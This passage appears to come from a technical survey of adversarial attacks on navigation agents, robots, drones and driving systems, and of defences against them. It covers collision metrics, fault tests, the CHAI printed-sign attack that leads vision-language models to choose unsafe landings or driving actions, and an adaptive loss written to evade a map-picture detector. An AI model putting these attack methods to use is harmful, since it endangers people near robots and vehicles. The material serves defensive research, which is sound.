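With an opacity of 0.2, a black point on a white surface darkens it by 51 levels out of 255, and with 0.6 by 153 levels. Chen and colleagues tested several opacities before the second stage of their method, which adjusts the opacity point by point. These are the shares of views in which the detector missed the television, compared with 19.01% when there was no patch:

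| Opacity | Computed colours | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.31% | 24.79% |
| 0.4 | 71.90% | 21.49% |
| 0.6 | 90.91% | 15.70% |
| 0.8 | 87.60% | 29.75% |

The paper describes the patch as nearly invisible at an opacity of 0.2, but at that level it hardly worked and did no better than random colours. The researchers chose 0.6 as a compromise. The second stage doesn't seem designed to make the patch harder to see, because the published loss rewards only the detector's errors, not transparency.

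Chen and colleagues' example pictures show a less obtrusive patch after the second stage, but the patch was easier to see in the navigation tests, which didn't reproduce its transparency. The researchers suggest printing the patch on transparent paper and leave tests of how visible it is to people for future work.

Changes to furniture colour are even easier to see. Yang and colleagues allow an object's colour to change by the equivalent of about 77 grey levels. Anyone could see a change that large, but a hotel guest might mistake a recoloured sofa for one with unusual upholstery, though its owner probably wouldn't.

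The lighting changes in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* are less likely to look suspicious, because people expect lamps to be bright or dim and to go on and off. This is most true of steady lighting, since a flickering lamp would soon attract attention.

### When nobody is watching

If an attacker alters only the camera stream, people near the robot see no change in their surroundings. A delivery robot may also work for hours without anyone looking at its video. Even an obvious pattern could then go unnoticed, and a small ε would matter only if software checked the images or someone reviewed the recording later.

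Stored maps probably get even less attention. An operator has little reason to look through hundreds of map pictures while the robot seems to be working. Small changes would still help the attacker if the robot went to the wrong place and someone examined the map to find out why.

Someone who watches the video may notice more than tests with still pictures suggest. A universal perturbation stays in the same place on the screen while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a windscreen. A pattern that the attacker recomputes for every frame may flicker. A patch in a room has neither problem, but the people who live there can look at it from any distance for as long as they like.

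## What failures and unsafe outcomes follow?

A robot that stops harmlessly in a hallway and one that drives into a glass door both count as failures in the success rate (SR), so researchers have to record what the agent did to judge how dangerous an attack is. Attacked indoor agents have stopped early, missed the object they were looking for and gone to the wrong place. The studies of those attacks don't count collisions, and most measurements of physical danger come from cars and drones.

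| What the agent does | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|
| Stops early | Measured in Yang and colleagues' attack on HAMT with recoloured objects. |
| Wanders until the command limit | Inferred from Ying and colleagues' average rewards. Nobody counted these episodes. |
| Misses the goal object | Measured in Chen and colleagues' tests with a patch on the object. |
| Ends at the wrong place | Measured for HAMT in simulation. For LM-Nav, Islam and colleagues measured only the planned route. |
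| Collides | Not counted in the indoor attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues counted at-fault collisions, but on planned paths that no car drove. |
| Enters a hazardous area | Measured with readable signs, which are not hidden perturbations. |

### Why SR and SPL hide collisions

SR and SPL depend only on success and path length, and hitting a table changes neither of these directly.

As Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) explain in *RVN-Bench*, the Habitat simulator has a precomputed map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. If a forward command would take the robot outside this area, the simulator puts it at the edge instead. The robot can't pass through obstacles, but the simulator doesn't calculate the force of the impact. Software can detect the collision by checking whether the robot moved less than commanded, but the standard scores ignore this information.

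An attack could cause many collisions without lowering an agent's SR or SPL. Suppose an agent has to travel 10 m in a straight line, which takes 40 forward commands, and on the way it drives into furniture 100 times without moving. The blocked commands add nothing to its path length, and it stays well within its limit of 500 commands. Its SR and SPL are therefore both 1, although that many collisions would be unacceptable in a home.

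According to Lee and colleagues, the benchmarks Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench ignore collisions, while HabiCrowd counts collisions with pedestrians but not with walls or furniture. *RVN-Bench* ends the episode at the first collision, so an agent can't succeed after hitting something.

An agent on a viewpoint graph can't collide with anything, because no command leads into a wall or a table. Li and Jiang tested AdvNav on such a graph, and Yang and colleagues tested their recoloured furniture on one too, so neither study could have observed a collision. On a physical robot, a separate controller would have to drive from one viewpoint to the next, and the risk of a crash would depend largely on that controller.

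The usual scores also don't measure whether the agent stops somewhere hazardous. They depend on its distance from the goal, so an agent that stops at the top of a staircase gets the same score as one that stops equally far from the goal in an empty room.

### What goes wrong without an attacker?

Agents also fail in all of these ways when a camera or motor is faulty. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) simulated seven camera faults and four movement faults in 15 apartments, with about 1,100 episodes for each task. The PointGoal agents had GPS and compass readings, but the ObjectGoal agents had only their cameras. The table shows success rates under some of these faults, with the camera faults at their highest severity.

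| Fault | PointGoal, colour | PointGoal, colour and depth | ObjectGoal, colour | ObjectGoal, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Camera out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Sideways drift when driving | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
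| One turn command fails | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

Dirt on the lens cut the colour-only PointGoal agent's success rate by 65 percentage points, even though nobody had designed the dirt pattern to mislead it. A depth sensor almost eliminated this loss, but the depth images stayed clean in these tests, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would perform against an attacker who alters both colour and depth images.

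Chattopadhyay and colleagues also recorded how the colour-only agents failed. Without a fault, the PointGoal agent made an average of 2.57 failed moves per episode, which in this simulator are collisions. With the camera out of focus, it made 14.59. Sideways drift raised the average to 11.83, more than four times the fault-free figure, but lowered the success rate by only three points, so drift would look almost harmless if judged by success rate alone.

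The type of failure depended on the agent's task. With the camera out of focus, the PointGoal agent failed 24% of its episodes but stopped too early in less than 1%. Since an episode ends only when the agent stops or reaches the 300-command limit, nearly all of these failures must have been timeouts. The position readings evidently prevented premature stops despite the blurred images.

The ObjectGoal agent has to recognise its goal, and it often stopped when the object was out of range or out of sight. The rate was 62% without a fault and 79% with the camera out of focus. Another version of the agent stopped automatically once the object was close enough and visible. Its success rate was 7 points higher than the ordinary agent's without a fault and 14 points higher with both blur and drift. An attack that disturbs object recognition might therefore cause early stops in one agent and endless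 wandering in another.

How much an image fault hurt classification poorly predicted how much it hurt navigation. Speckle noise reduced a standard image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 8%, while dirt on the lens reduced it only to 20%. But dirt hurt the colour-only PointGoal agent far more than speckle noise did.

These agents are several years old, and *ROBUSTNAV* tested them only in simulation. More recent tests on real robots show that collisions are still common.

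### Collisions on real robots

In March 2026, *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* reported tests of five models that steer a robot by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of a route. The researchers used two robots, a four-legged Spot and a tracked vehicle called Bunker, in five places. Spot has a built-in controller that prevents collisions, so they counted collisions only with Bunker, in two indoor settings: a straight 3.7 m corridor with a cardboard box at the end, and a 28 m loop through an office. Each run ended at the first collision.

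| Model | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office | Signalled arrival, office | Average distance from goal, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9.5 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.5 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7.2 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The robot collided in 25 of 55 runs with no attacker involved, hitting door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. The researchers blame training data with too few examples of collisions and recovery, and models that don't explicitly represent the shape of a room.

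ViNT rarely collided in the office, but the table shows that it signalled arrival in nine of ten runs even though its average distance from the goal was 3.5 m. A robot like this can report success from the wrong place, and an operator who relies on its signal won't notice.

With so few runs, only the largest differences between models are reliable, such as NaviBridger's nine office collisions compared with ViNT's one. Collisions also depend heavily on the setting. In *CARE* (2025), NoMaD and ViNT completed all ten trials in a familiar environment without a collision, but NoMaD collided in every corridor run of the 2026 test.

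The 2026 test also examined motion blur and sun flare, which the researchers added to the stored route pictures, leaving the live camera images unchanged. They tested only GNM and ViNT, the two models that had succeeded in the corridor. The models signalled arrival in all six runs with clean pictures and in 8 of 12 runs with altered ones.

The robot still got close to the goal, ending an average of 0.2 m to 0.6 m away with altered pictures, compared with 0.3 m for GNM and 0.4 m for ViNT with clean ones. The alterations mainly made it worse at recognising the goal, not at following the route. The published results for these runs don't include collisions. Islam and colleagues also altered stored pictures, but they computed their changes to select a false route. Ordinary blur on the pictures along a single fixed route can't test that kind of redirection.

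The effect of a wrong command can depend on whether the robot has collision protection. If the navigation model sends a command that would walk Spot into a wall, Spot's collision controller stops it, and the robot may get stuck. Bunker has no such protection, so it hits the wall.

### From a wrong detection to a crash

A self-driving car has similar layers of processing between its camera and its brakes. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether patches that hide a stop sign from an object detector also make a car drive past it.

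Researchers printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, filmed them along a real road from distances of 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed them. The most effective attack succeeded in 71.2% of cases. The researchers then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at the measured rates, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. In this closed-loop test, the car acted on each detection, and its new position affected what it detected next.

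The car never drove past the stop line. Its software tracks objects across frames, so it doesn't need to detect the stop sign in every one. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. One attack cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% at 20 to 25 m, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, early enough for the car to brake. Chen and colleagues' patched television showed a similar gap between missed detections and failed journeys.

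Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the layers after the detector, based on the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size at the distances that matter. It raised the violation rate by around 70%. The earlier attacks did not account for those layers, which stopped them from causing any violations, so the increase is presumably in percentage points.

A few perception errors can also cause a failure if they come at the right moment. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for mistakes in the list of detected objects that would make a driving planner fail. In a left-turn scenario, it found failures that needed only one, two or six missed detections. The search changed the list directly, so it doesn't show that an attacker could produce those mistakes by altering a camera image.

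*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports a crash caused by false data in a closed-loop simulation of cars that share sensor data. The attacker controls one car and alters shared data, rather than camera pixels, to make another vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position. When a car in the next lane appeared to be in the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road. When a stopped car ahead appeared to be out of the lane, the victim hit it. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

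*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) describes the attack closest to a hidden perturbation on a moving vehicle. It targets a car or drone that follows an object by keeping the detector's box around it in the middle of the image. A malicious program on the vehicle alters the images so that the detector misplaces the box, and the vehicle steers towards the false position. A learning algorithm, rewarded for outcomes such as a collision, chooses where to put the box, and a second component decides at each step whether an attack is likely to work.

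Yoon and colleagues tested their attack in simulation and on a small drone in an office. They limited the strength of the changes to make them less noticeable. The attack shows how an attacker can account for the vehicle's motion when calculating the changes. But a vehicle that only follows a box is easier to mislead than an agent that must interpret a route instruction, because every shift of the box directly changes the steering.

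Other studies measure a step that could lead to an accident but leave out the accident itself:

- In *FlyTrap* (2025), a printed umbrella makes a drone's tracking software fly closer to the person it is following, near enough for a capture or a crash. For safety, the researchers moved the drone by hand on the ground in the physical closed-loop test, so nothing crashed.
- *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) examines attacks on the software that a robot uses to recognise where it is. The tests used recorded datasets, with 100 repetitions on each, so any danger from the wrong position estimates is an inference.

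Driving software also fails dangerously when nobody is attacking it. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for traffic scenes that Apollo, a widely used driving system, misperceives. Of 1,200 simulated drives, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination. In one, Apollo never detected a deer and hit it. Fewer than 1% of drives had a bad outcome, even in a search for weaknesses, and most perception errors apparently had no serious consequence.

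### Unsafe landings caused by readable signs

CHAI, the sign attack by Burbano and colleagues, produces the highest rates of dangerous decisions. In one task, a drone making an emergency landing uses a vision-language model to choose the safer of two roofs. One roof is empty, and the attacker puts a sign on the other, which is full of people. In another task, DriveLM, a driving agent built on a vision-language model, chooses what a car should do next. In the third, a drone looks for a particular police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car "POLICE SANTA CRUZ".

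Press coverage such as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports success rates of 68.1% for the unsafe landings and 81.8% for the driving decisions. The paper gives the same driving figure but a higher landing figure, 72.75%, for GPT-4o on the images the researchers used to design the signs. The table shows results on new images, where an attack counts as successful if the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

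| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the attack itself added much less for that model, only 18 points in the driving task.

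These percentages are based on answers to still pictures, so the "landings" in the table didn't happen, even in simulation. Burbano and colleagues ran a separate closed-loop test in the drone simulator AirSim, with debris instead of people on the unsafe roof. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign that read "Safe to land", it landed on the roof with debris in 92% of runs. They don't report how many runs they did, but the contrast with the runs without a sign is strong evidence that nothing later in the system corrected the model's mistake.

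The test with a physical robot car was less complete, as it measured wrong commands rather than collisions. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was "stop". The researchers photographed the scene with the car's camera, with and without a printed sign, and counted how often the model ordered the car to proceed. GPT-4o did so 4% of the time without the sign, 88% with the sign on the other robot, and 93% with it beside the route. One answer began with a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think it was safe.

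CHAI helps judge invisible perturbations because it shows what can happen after a model chooses the wrong action. If an invisible pattern made the drone's model choose the same roof, the drone would probably land there too. But the experiments don't show that an invisible pattern could do this, and two of them suggest it would be harder.

The first experiment tested the landing sign's wording separately from its colours. A sign with optimised colours but unsuitable words worked on GPT-4o 6% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and the full method 73%. The colours therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with words that the model could read.

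In the second test, the researchers replaced the sign with an unreadable patch computed from the weights of another model, LLaVA-1.6. The tested model never gave the unsafe answer without a patch, but did so in 10% of cases with a patch covering 5.5% of the image and in 40% with one covering 64%. The researchers suggest that the smaller patch had too little influence on the whole picture, and that the tested model's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to force a particular final answer.

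This comparison is limited because the patch and the sign attacked different models, and a stronger method might have found a better patch. A patch also differs from a faint change to every pixel. NVIDIA's red-light demonstration reversed a model's answer with such a change, but only for a single picture.

### Attacks on robots in everyday use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on simulators, recorded data or robots they controlled. None was a confirmed attack by an outsider on a robot in everyday use. The closest case is a test, cited by Yoon and colleagues, in which three small stickers on a road misled Tesla's driving system.

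A real attack could be hard to recognise. A delivery robot that an attacker has sent down the wrong corridor looks the same as one that has made an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are frequent. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the robot's recorded images or stored map, and would have to rerun the model on them both with the suspicious pattern and with random changes of the same size.

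## Which defences help, and how far?

Training can protect agents in Atari games against very small changes to the image, and for some agents researchers can prove a limit on the damage. Neither result comes from robots navigating buildings. No published test seems to show a defence protecting a navigation agent's camera images against an attacker who adapts to it. Recent attack studies leave defences to later work. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* proposes lighting-aware training, and Li and Jiang suggest adversarial training.

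### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. For an image classifier, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training picture x, a method such as PGD searches for the pattern δ that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. The correct label y stays the same.

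Reinforcement learning has no such labels, because the agent has to discover good commands by trying them. If an attack makes the agent fail from the start, it probably sees too few successes to learn from. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that simple adversarial training often makes learning unstable. Three simulated walking robots were trained with PPO, the algorithm also used for the PointGoal agents that Ying and colleagues attacked. The robots earned rewards of 3,168, 4,620 and 5,271 after normal training, but only 174, −11 and 234 after training with attacks on half of the steps, even when not under attack.

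Adversarial training has worked better on route instructions. In *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to replace one important word at each step, for example "table" with "stairs". The navigation agent learned to reach its goal anyway and to identify the replaced word. They report better navigation than earlier methods on two tasks. The attacker never changed the images, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would withstand a visual perturbation.

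### The world stays the same, but the view changes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* bases its defence on the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In each true state s, the attacker shows the agent a different state ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The next state and the reward still depend on s, as in Ying and colleagues' later model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* points out that some research on "robust" reinforcement learning covers a different problem, in which the world changes, as when a slippery floor alters the effect of a forward command. A sticker on the lens changes only what the agent sees.

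An example with three states shows why the policy that is best without an attacker can do badly under attack. In each state, one of two commands earns a point. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always gives the right command earns 100 points. If the attacker can show any state in place of any other, it can make that policy give the wrong command every time and earn nothing. A policy that ignores the observation and chooses at random earns 50 points on average, with or without the attacker.

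Under Ying and colleagues' attack, an agent with a colour camera did far worse than an agent with no camera. A defence therefore has to limit how far the agent's commands depend on small details of the image without making the agent ignore the image. There is also a proof that a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) may have no policy that is best in every state, so protecting the agent in one state can make it perform worse in another.

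### Keeping the command stable within ε

The defence adds a penalty, called a regulariser, to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

Here D measures the difference between the agent's command probabilities for the true observation s and for an altered observation ŝ. B(s) is the set of observations within ε of s, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent still learns from rewards, but it also learns to keep its command probabilities nearly constant when the observation changes by at most ε.

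A theorem in the paper justifies the penalty. It limits the loss of expected reward to α times the largest change in probabilities, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes), where

α = 2 · [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · (largest reward in one step)

With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The discounted total must lie between −100 and 100 times that reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times the largest reward. The theorem gives a tighter limit than this only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%. It gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but it is too loose to guarantee much for a typical agent.

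For agents that always take the highest-scoring command, the regulariser works directly on the decision margin:

penalty = max{ −(worst margin within ε), −c }

If an attack could reduce a margin from 0.6 to −0.17, as in the earlier linear example, the penalty is 0.17. Training lowers the penalty by changing the weights. The penalty reaches its minimum once even the worst altered image leaves a margin of at least c.

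To calculate the penalty, the training program has to find the worst image. PGD searches for it but may miss it. The alternative, convex relaxation, replaces the network with a simpler one that is guaranteed to cover the worst case, so it can overestimate the danger but never underestimate it. It can also prove that certain commands won't change. These are average scores over 50 episodes at ε = 1/255, or one grey level:

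| Training | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Adversarial training | 10.1 | −21.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 1,126 | 9 |
| Regulariser with PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| Regulariser with convex relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

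With convex relaxation, the attack did almost no damage. The defence lowered the clean score by 12% in Freeway and 6% in BankHeist. Using 50 PGD steps instead of 10 didn't make the attack stronger. The method proved that no permitted change could alter any command in the Pong and Freeway episodes, but in a fourth game, RoadRunner, it could prove this for only 47.5% of commands.

The defence was less complete for the walking robots, whose observations are lists of measurements such as joint positions. Humanoid earned a reward of 6,074 under the strongest attack, compared with 884 after ordinary training, but Hopper still lost 60% of its reward and Walker2d lost 50%. Without an attack, rewards on these tasks did not fall when the researchers used their other method of finding the worst observation, a random gradient search.

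An attacker can try to overcome these defences with a larger budget or a better search. A budget of one grey level is an eighth of that used in the main attack on driving planners. In the later paper on learned adversaries, agents train alongside an attacker that also learns, to prepare them for a better search. Nobody seems to have retrained a building-navigation agent with the regulariser and then repeated Ying and colleagues' attack on it.

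### Proving that one command won't change

A defence that survives known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *CROP* that attackers have repeatedly adapted to defences supported only by experiments. Their method instead uses randomised smoothing to give a guarantee. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation and averages the agent's value estimates for each command. The average changes only slowly as the observation changes, because the noisy versions of two similar images overlap.

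If the best command has an average value of q₁ and the second-best q₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, the command can't change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With q₁ = 0.70 and q₂ = 0.40, r is 0.39σ. More noise would give a larger guarantee if q₁ and q₂ stayed the same, but it also blurs the difference between the commands, which brings q₁ and q₂ closer together.

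The radius r limits the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the guarantee is hard to use for large images. If each of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image changes by 1/255, the norm is 1.74. To guarantee the command in this example against that change, σ would have to be about 4.5, which is more than four times the range from black to white, and no agent could recognise a room through so much noise.

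### Proving something about the whole journey

Guarantees for individual commands also may not ensure that the agent reaches its destination. If a method certifies 39 of an agent's 40 commands but not the one at a doorway, the agent might still enter the wrong room. One of Wu and colleagues' algorithms addresses this by following every route the attacker could force and reporting the lowest reward. It requires a deterministic environment, and the number of routes can grow very quickly. Twenty uncertain choices between two commands give about a million combinations.

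Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the result of the episode directly, even if some commands change along the way. Their agent adds one random noise pattern to each observation, so it needs almost no extra computing time. If it succeeds with probability p without an attacker, its success rate under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

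where B is the ℓ₂ norm of all the changes in the episode taken together. The proof had to deal with an attacker who watches how the agent reacts to earlier noise and adapts. It shows that the worst such attacker is no more dangerous than one who spends the entire budget on a single value in the first observation.

If the attacker can change each of H observations by ε in ℓ₂ norm, B is ε√H. The table assumes an agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes with its own noise switched on, and an attacker with ε = 0.1σ. The last column uses Wu and colleagues' bound on the average reward, which subtracts √(2/π) · ε√H/σ from the success rate.

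| Commands in the episode | B/σ | Guaranteed success, Kumar and colleagues | Guaranteed success, Wu and colleagues' average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 88% | 82% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 78% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 61% | 10% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 24% | none |

Wu and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which in this example guarantees that the median episode succeeds for journeys of up to 164 commands.

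The published tests used games and simple control tasks. Kumar and colleagues certified one round of Pong (about 100 steps), 250 steps of Freeway, and two control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's score under a real attack. But the guarantee did not extend well to a full game of Pong. An attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allowed, either because the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

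Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a simulated motorway. In Freeway, more smoothing helped agents that had learned to keep their commands stable but hardly helped those with ordinary or simple adversarial training, so smoothing works best combined with robust training. Pong agents tolerated noise of only about 0.01 to 0.03, which keeps the guarantees small. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this work to guarantees for the average reward when an attacker alters either observations or actions.

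These guarantees need many trial runs because p has to be estimated. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per agent. Their general formula for scores gives a statistical margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 14 points for 100 episodes. The estimate holds only for episodes like those in the trial, so a guarantee from one building doesn't apply to another.

An attacker can also exceed the budget. If a patch covers 5% of a 256 × 256 colour image and changes each value there by half the range, the norm in a single frame is about 50, which is 28 times the norm of a one-level change to the whole image. For patches, *Safety of Embodied Navigation* describes a different kind of certified defence, a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. According to the survey, researchers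 developed several of these patch defences for images in general and not for embodied agents.

### Detecting altered map pictures

Islam and colleagues, who sent LM-Nav along false routes by altering its stored pictures, also propose a way to detect altered pictures. Their detector computes a picture's CLIP embedding before and after adding weak Gaussian noise to the picture. The noise changes the embeddings of altered pictures much more than those of unaltered ones, so the detector flags a picture if the difference exceeds a threshold.

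The test used the larger LM-Nav map and an altered copy of it. With a noise level of 0.00001 and a threshold of 0.203, the detector was right 96.3% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.961. F1 combines the share of altered samples the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the test had equal numbers of altered and clean samples, these figures imply that the detector missed about 7% of the altered samples and wrongly flagged roughly 1% or fewer of the clean ones.

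The detector would be a useful check for a robot operator. If an attacker altered eight pictures and the detector had an independent 7% chance of missing each one, it would almost certainly catch at least one. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone would have to check about six clean pictures in a map of 556. The real error rates could be higher, because Islam and colleagues seem to have chosen the noise level and threshold using the same map they report results on. They warn that the useful range of noise may differ for other datasets.

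If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the detector's noise is about a hundredth of the typical rounding error from saving a picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. Saving an altered picture could therefore move its embedding more than the noise does, and might undo part of the attack or make it harder to detect. The published test doesn't establish whether this happens.

Islam and colleagues did not try the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could add the detector's measurement to the loss:

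L′ = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_tg)‖² + λ · E ‖f(x₀ + Δx + n) − f(x₀ + Δx)‖²

The first term is the original attack's objective, which matches the altered picture to the target. The second term is low when random noise n hardly moves the embedding, and λ sets its weight. An attacker who found a picture with low values for both would get past the detector. The change to the picture might have to be larger and easier to see, but this would need to be tested.

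### Cleaning the image

An operator could instead try to remove a perturbation with a denoising filter or JPEG compression before the picture reaches the network. Both methods mainly remove fine detail. A denoising filter often replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and stores the fine ones less precisely.

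The table shows what happens to a striped pattern when a filter averages every five neighbouring pixels across the stripes.

| Distance from one bright stripe to the next | Strength left after the filter |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 20% |
| 8 pixels | 48% |
| 16 pixels | 85% |
| 64 pixels | 99% |

A filter like this removes most of a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel, but hardly affects AdvNav's smooth haze. Li and Jiang say their pattern resists standard preprocessing, whereas denoising or lowering the resolution may weaken Gaussian noise. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with either. A filter that restores contrast might work better on haze than one that blurs the image.

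Cleaning images also removes detail the agent needs, and blurred images caused many extra failures in *ROBUSTNAV*. An agent trained on filtered images would probably lose less performance.

An attacker with the model's weights can include the filter when computing the gradient. An attacker who uses queries doesn't need to know about the filter, because a search like AdvNav's would select patterns that survive it. A fair test of filtering therefore has to rerun the search on the defended agent. Testing on old patterns would only show that the defence works against attackers who haven't adapted to it.

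*Safety of Embodied Navigation* describes defences that find adversarial patches and remove them. In navigation, removing a patch could cause harm. HAMT often failed under a well-placed black mask, so an attacker might put a conspicuous patch next to an important doorway so that the defence blanks out that part of the view.

### Using more frames and another sensor

A moving robot sees the same place many times, so it can take a majority vote across frames. If an attack misleads the agent in 30% of frames and the errors are independent, a vote over five frames would be wrong only 16% of the time. But if the attack works in 60% of frames, voting raises the error to 68%. A universal perturbation also tends to cause the same error in similar frames, so the votes wouldn't be independent.

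A universal perturbation is the same in every frame, however, so a defender could detect it by averaging many frames from a moving camera, which blurs the scene but preserves a fixed pattern. If scene brightness varies by about 60 grey levels at each pixel, an average of 1,000 unrelated views would vary by only about two, and a pattern of eight levels would stand out. The software would have to compare this average with one from a trusted period, because even clean frames don't average to a uniform image; ceilings, for example, are usually brighter than floors. This method is commonly used to find dust on a lens, but it has not been tested against the navigation attacks discussed here. An attacker could evade it by computing a new pattern for every frame.

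*Safety of Embodied Navigation* also describes an active defence against patches, which uses feedback from earlier views to counter a patch in the current view. A patch fitted to only a few viewing angles may stop working when the camera moves, so a robot could move sideways before deciding when its confidence is low. Chen and colleagues fitted their patch to 20 views to guard against this.

A second sensor makes an attack harder if the attacker can't alter both. In *ROBUSTNAV*, clean depth images protected PointGoal agents from the effects of a dirty lens much better than they protected ObjectGoal agents, probably because depth gives the shape of a room but often not enough detail to identify an object. Depth images can also be attacked, as Ying and colleagues showed with depth-only agents.

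### Preventing a crash

A separate collision-avoidance layer checks each command against distance measurements and stops the robot if there is an obstacle in the way. It can use simple geometry instead of a trained network. A robot moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs

0.2 + 1² / (2 · 1) = 0.7 m

to stop. The layer therefore has to override the navigation network whenever an obstacle ahead is closer than 0.7 m plus a safety margin.

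Small changes to depth readings can't have a large effect on a rule that stops the robot at a set distance from obstacles. If the sensor's range is 10 m and an attacker can change each reading by at most 3% of that range, an obstacle can appear at most 30 cm further away than it is. Adding 30 cm to the stopping distance cancels the attack, although the robot may then stop at narrow doors. A neural network that takes the same depth image as input has no such simple limit on its error.

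A safety layer works best with a sensor that the attacker doesn't control, such as a laser scanner or a bumper. Laser scanners can miss glass, and one that points straight ahead may miss a descending staircase, so one sensor is rarely enough. The collision controller on the four-legged Spot robot is a layer of this kind, but *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* didn't test it under attack. An attacker could still make a protected robot stand in front of a wall until its battery runs out.

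### Preventing a wrong destination

Collision avoidance doesn't help if the wrong route is safe to drive, as in Islam and colleagues' attack, because it intervenes only when the robot might hit something.

Ordinary computer security would help more against that attack. When the operator records the map, software can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture and store the list where an attacker can't change it. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the robot can reject altered pictures before planning a route, and an adaptive attacker can't evade the check by making smaller changes. The check fails if the attacker altered the pictures before the operator made the list, and it can't detect a recoloured sofa or a patch in the building. Authenticating the camera stream similarly protects against someone who inserts a pattern between the camera and the network, but not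 against a sticker on the lens.

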